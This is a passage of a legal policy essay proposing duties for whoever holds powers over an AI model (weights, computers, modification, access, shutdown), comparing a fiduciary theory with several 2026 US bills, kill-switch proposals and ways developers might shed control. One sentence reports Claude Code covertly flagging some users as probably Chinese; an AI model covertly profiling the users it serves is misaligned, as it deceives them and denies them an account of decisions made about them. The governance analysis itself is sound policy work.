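These differences are reasons not to give every holder of AI all the duties of a trustee. A more modest proposal would match duties to control, as the functional approach does in occupation law. Lange allows for something similar. A company that sets the goals of training owes loyalty in setting them, one that monitors users owes care in doing so, and companies that share control share the duties. But Lange treats fiduciary status itself as all or nothing and lets only the demands of the duties vary.

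The following draft proposes duties for each power over a model. Most of these duties are not yet general law.

| Power | What its holder would owe | What it would not owe |
|---|---|---|
| Possessing the weights | Guard them against theft; report any loss at once | Supervise people who run other copies |
| Owning the computers | Give notice before cutting off a service that people depend on; obey lawful orders to stop a model | Check the model's answers |
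| Changing the model | Test each new version for serious dangers; tell users what has changed and why | Keep old versions running for ever |
| Deciding who may use it | Publish the criteria; give the real reasons for a refusal; hear appeals | Serve everyone |
| Shutting it down | Keep the means to do so in working order; use them in serious danger; warn dependants if time allows | Run the model at a loss |

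The duties about access come from administrative law. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that AI companies already use prices and software that routes requests to decide how much computing power each user gets. Such access might one day be essential to ordinary life. American agencies that distribute essential benefits must follow fair procedures and give their true reasons, rather than plausible ones invented afterwards. Courts can check whether they do, even when the courts lack the expertise to judge the decision itself. If AI companies had the same duties, Anthropic would have owed an explanation to any users whom Claude Code covertly flagged as probably Chinese.

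A holder of only one power over an AI model would owe few duties beyond those tied to that power. When the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5, for example, it would have owed the model's users a reason, a prompt review and as much warning as the danger allowed, but it would not have had to provide them with a working model.

A party with all five powers would owe more than the five sets of duties added together, because nobody else could notice or correct its mistakes. Lange's duty of care includes a duty to find out about harm, so a developer that could detect harm building up across many users but does not look is in breach, even if it could not have prevented the harm. A sole holder should also look for harm to non-users and let independent reviewers see enough to check its findings. It should also make itself replaceable by keeping the records and tools that would let customers leave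 or a successor take over, which is the nearest equivalent to an occupant's duty to make room for a government again.

A developer that monitors its users closely enough to protect them also gains power over them. Lange acknowledges this but does not settle how to balance the duty against privacy.

### Duties set by statute

A legislature can impose duties without deciding whether anyone is a trustee. By early December 2026, the US Congress had before it three main bills on the most capable models, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

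- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and the regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow.
- **The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
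- **The FRONTIER Act**, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Liability to third parties would give non-users a claim that does not depend on any undertaking to them, which Lange's theory cannot provide. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, says in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that under the bill Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise".

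A statute's requirements can also be far more exact than a trustee's duties. The original July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report serious incidents and publish a report on each new model. Larger developers must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must have an independent body assess them. The online commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* puts about five companies in that group. Fines for breaking the reporting rules could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according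 to Policy Gradients.

But the July text attaches these duties to training a model, not to controlling one. It defines a "frontier developer" as an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a large enough model. Of the three imagined holders, only the company clearly qualifies. The theft is a "critical safety incident", but thieves who only ran the stolen model would not be developers. A government agency that seized the model would not be one either, and the definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". Criminal law covers the thieves, and constitutional law limits the agency. A firm that lawfully buys the weights from a failed developer is a more worrying case, because it would hold every power over the model and seemingly owe none of the developer's duties.

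The threshold of 10^26 operations is also a problem because the July text lets the regulator raise it but not lower it. The regulator therefore could not use it to cover the advanced Claude models that Kaplan described. A test based on control would not exclude a model because of its operation count.

The July bill also deems protection against catastrophe acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A regulator might reasonably weigh benefits to millions against a small chance of disaster, but a trustee could not adopt this standard. A trustee may not risk one beneficiary's safety for the others' benefit, at least without authority to do so.

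Timing is a reason to favour a general duty, since most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Benthall and Shekman explain that the law keeps fiduciary duties broad so that they cover what the parties to a contract failed to foresee, and a broad duty could also cover what legislators failed to foresee. However, an engineer could learn very little from it about which tests to run. The best arrangement is probably a statute with specific duties for developers, plus a general duty of safekeeping for anyone who controls a dangerous model, however they came to have it.

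### Releasing, splitting and denying control

If control creates duties, a holder can try to shed them by giving up control, most simply by publishing a model's weights. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, releasing weights can count as a "substantial modification", which brings new reporting duties. Another bill, described in the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), would go further by requiring developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It is hard to see how a developer could publish such a system's weights and still comply.

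A milder rule would attach a duty to the decision to release. Since the developer cannot undo a release, it would first have to show that the model was acceptably safe in anyone's hands. English trust law has a comparable rule, under which a trustee who retires to let a successor misuse the fund remains liable. The milder rule would not treat every release as an evasion. Publishing weights also spreads power, which anyone who shares Pettit's concern about domination has some reason to welcome.

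A holder could also split its control by putting the weights in one company, the computers in a second and the decisions about access in a third. Mr Holland avoided liability in a similar way when he ran 42 companies through another company. The July FRONTIER Act addresses part of this by counting the revenue and spending of a developer's affiliates together with its own. But it defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary", so a subsidiary that a developer owns directly might not count, which is probably a drafting mistake. A safer test would be whether one party can direct the others. If the companies are independent and can refuse one another, splitting control reduces the danger and should reduce each company's duties.

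Denying control is harder to detect. A developer might design its service so that it could not see the harm it was doing, and say it did so to protect users' privacy. Lange distinguishes a design chosen for privacy from one chosen to avoid knowing, and would have developers document the reasons for their decisions so that outsiders can review them. But a design chosen to avoid knowing usually protects privacy too, and a company can write its documents with that review in mind. Reversing the burden of proof, as the International Court of Justice did for Uganda in Ituri, would be more reliable. A developer that had made itself unable to see or correct a serious harm would then have to show that a less drastic design would not have protected its users' privacy.

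Rules against giving up control also have a drawback. A developer that must be able to shut down every copy of its model can cut off everyone who depends on the model, and a government that can give the developer orders gains the same power.
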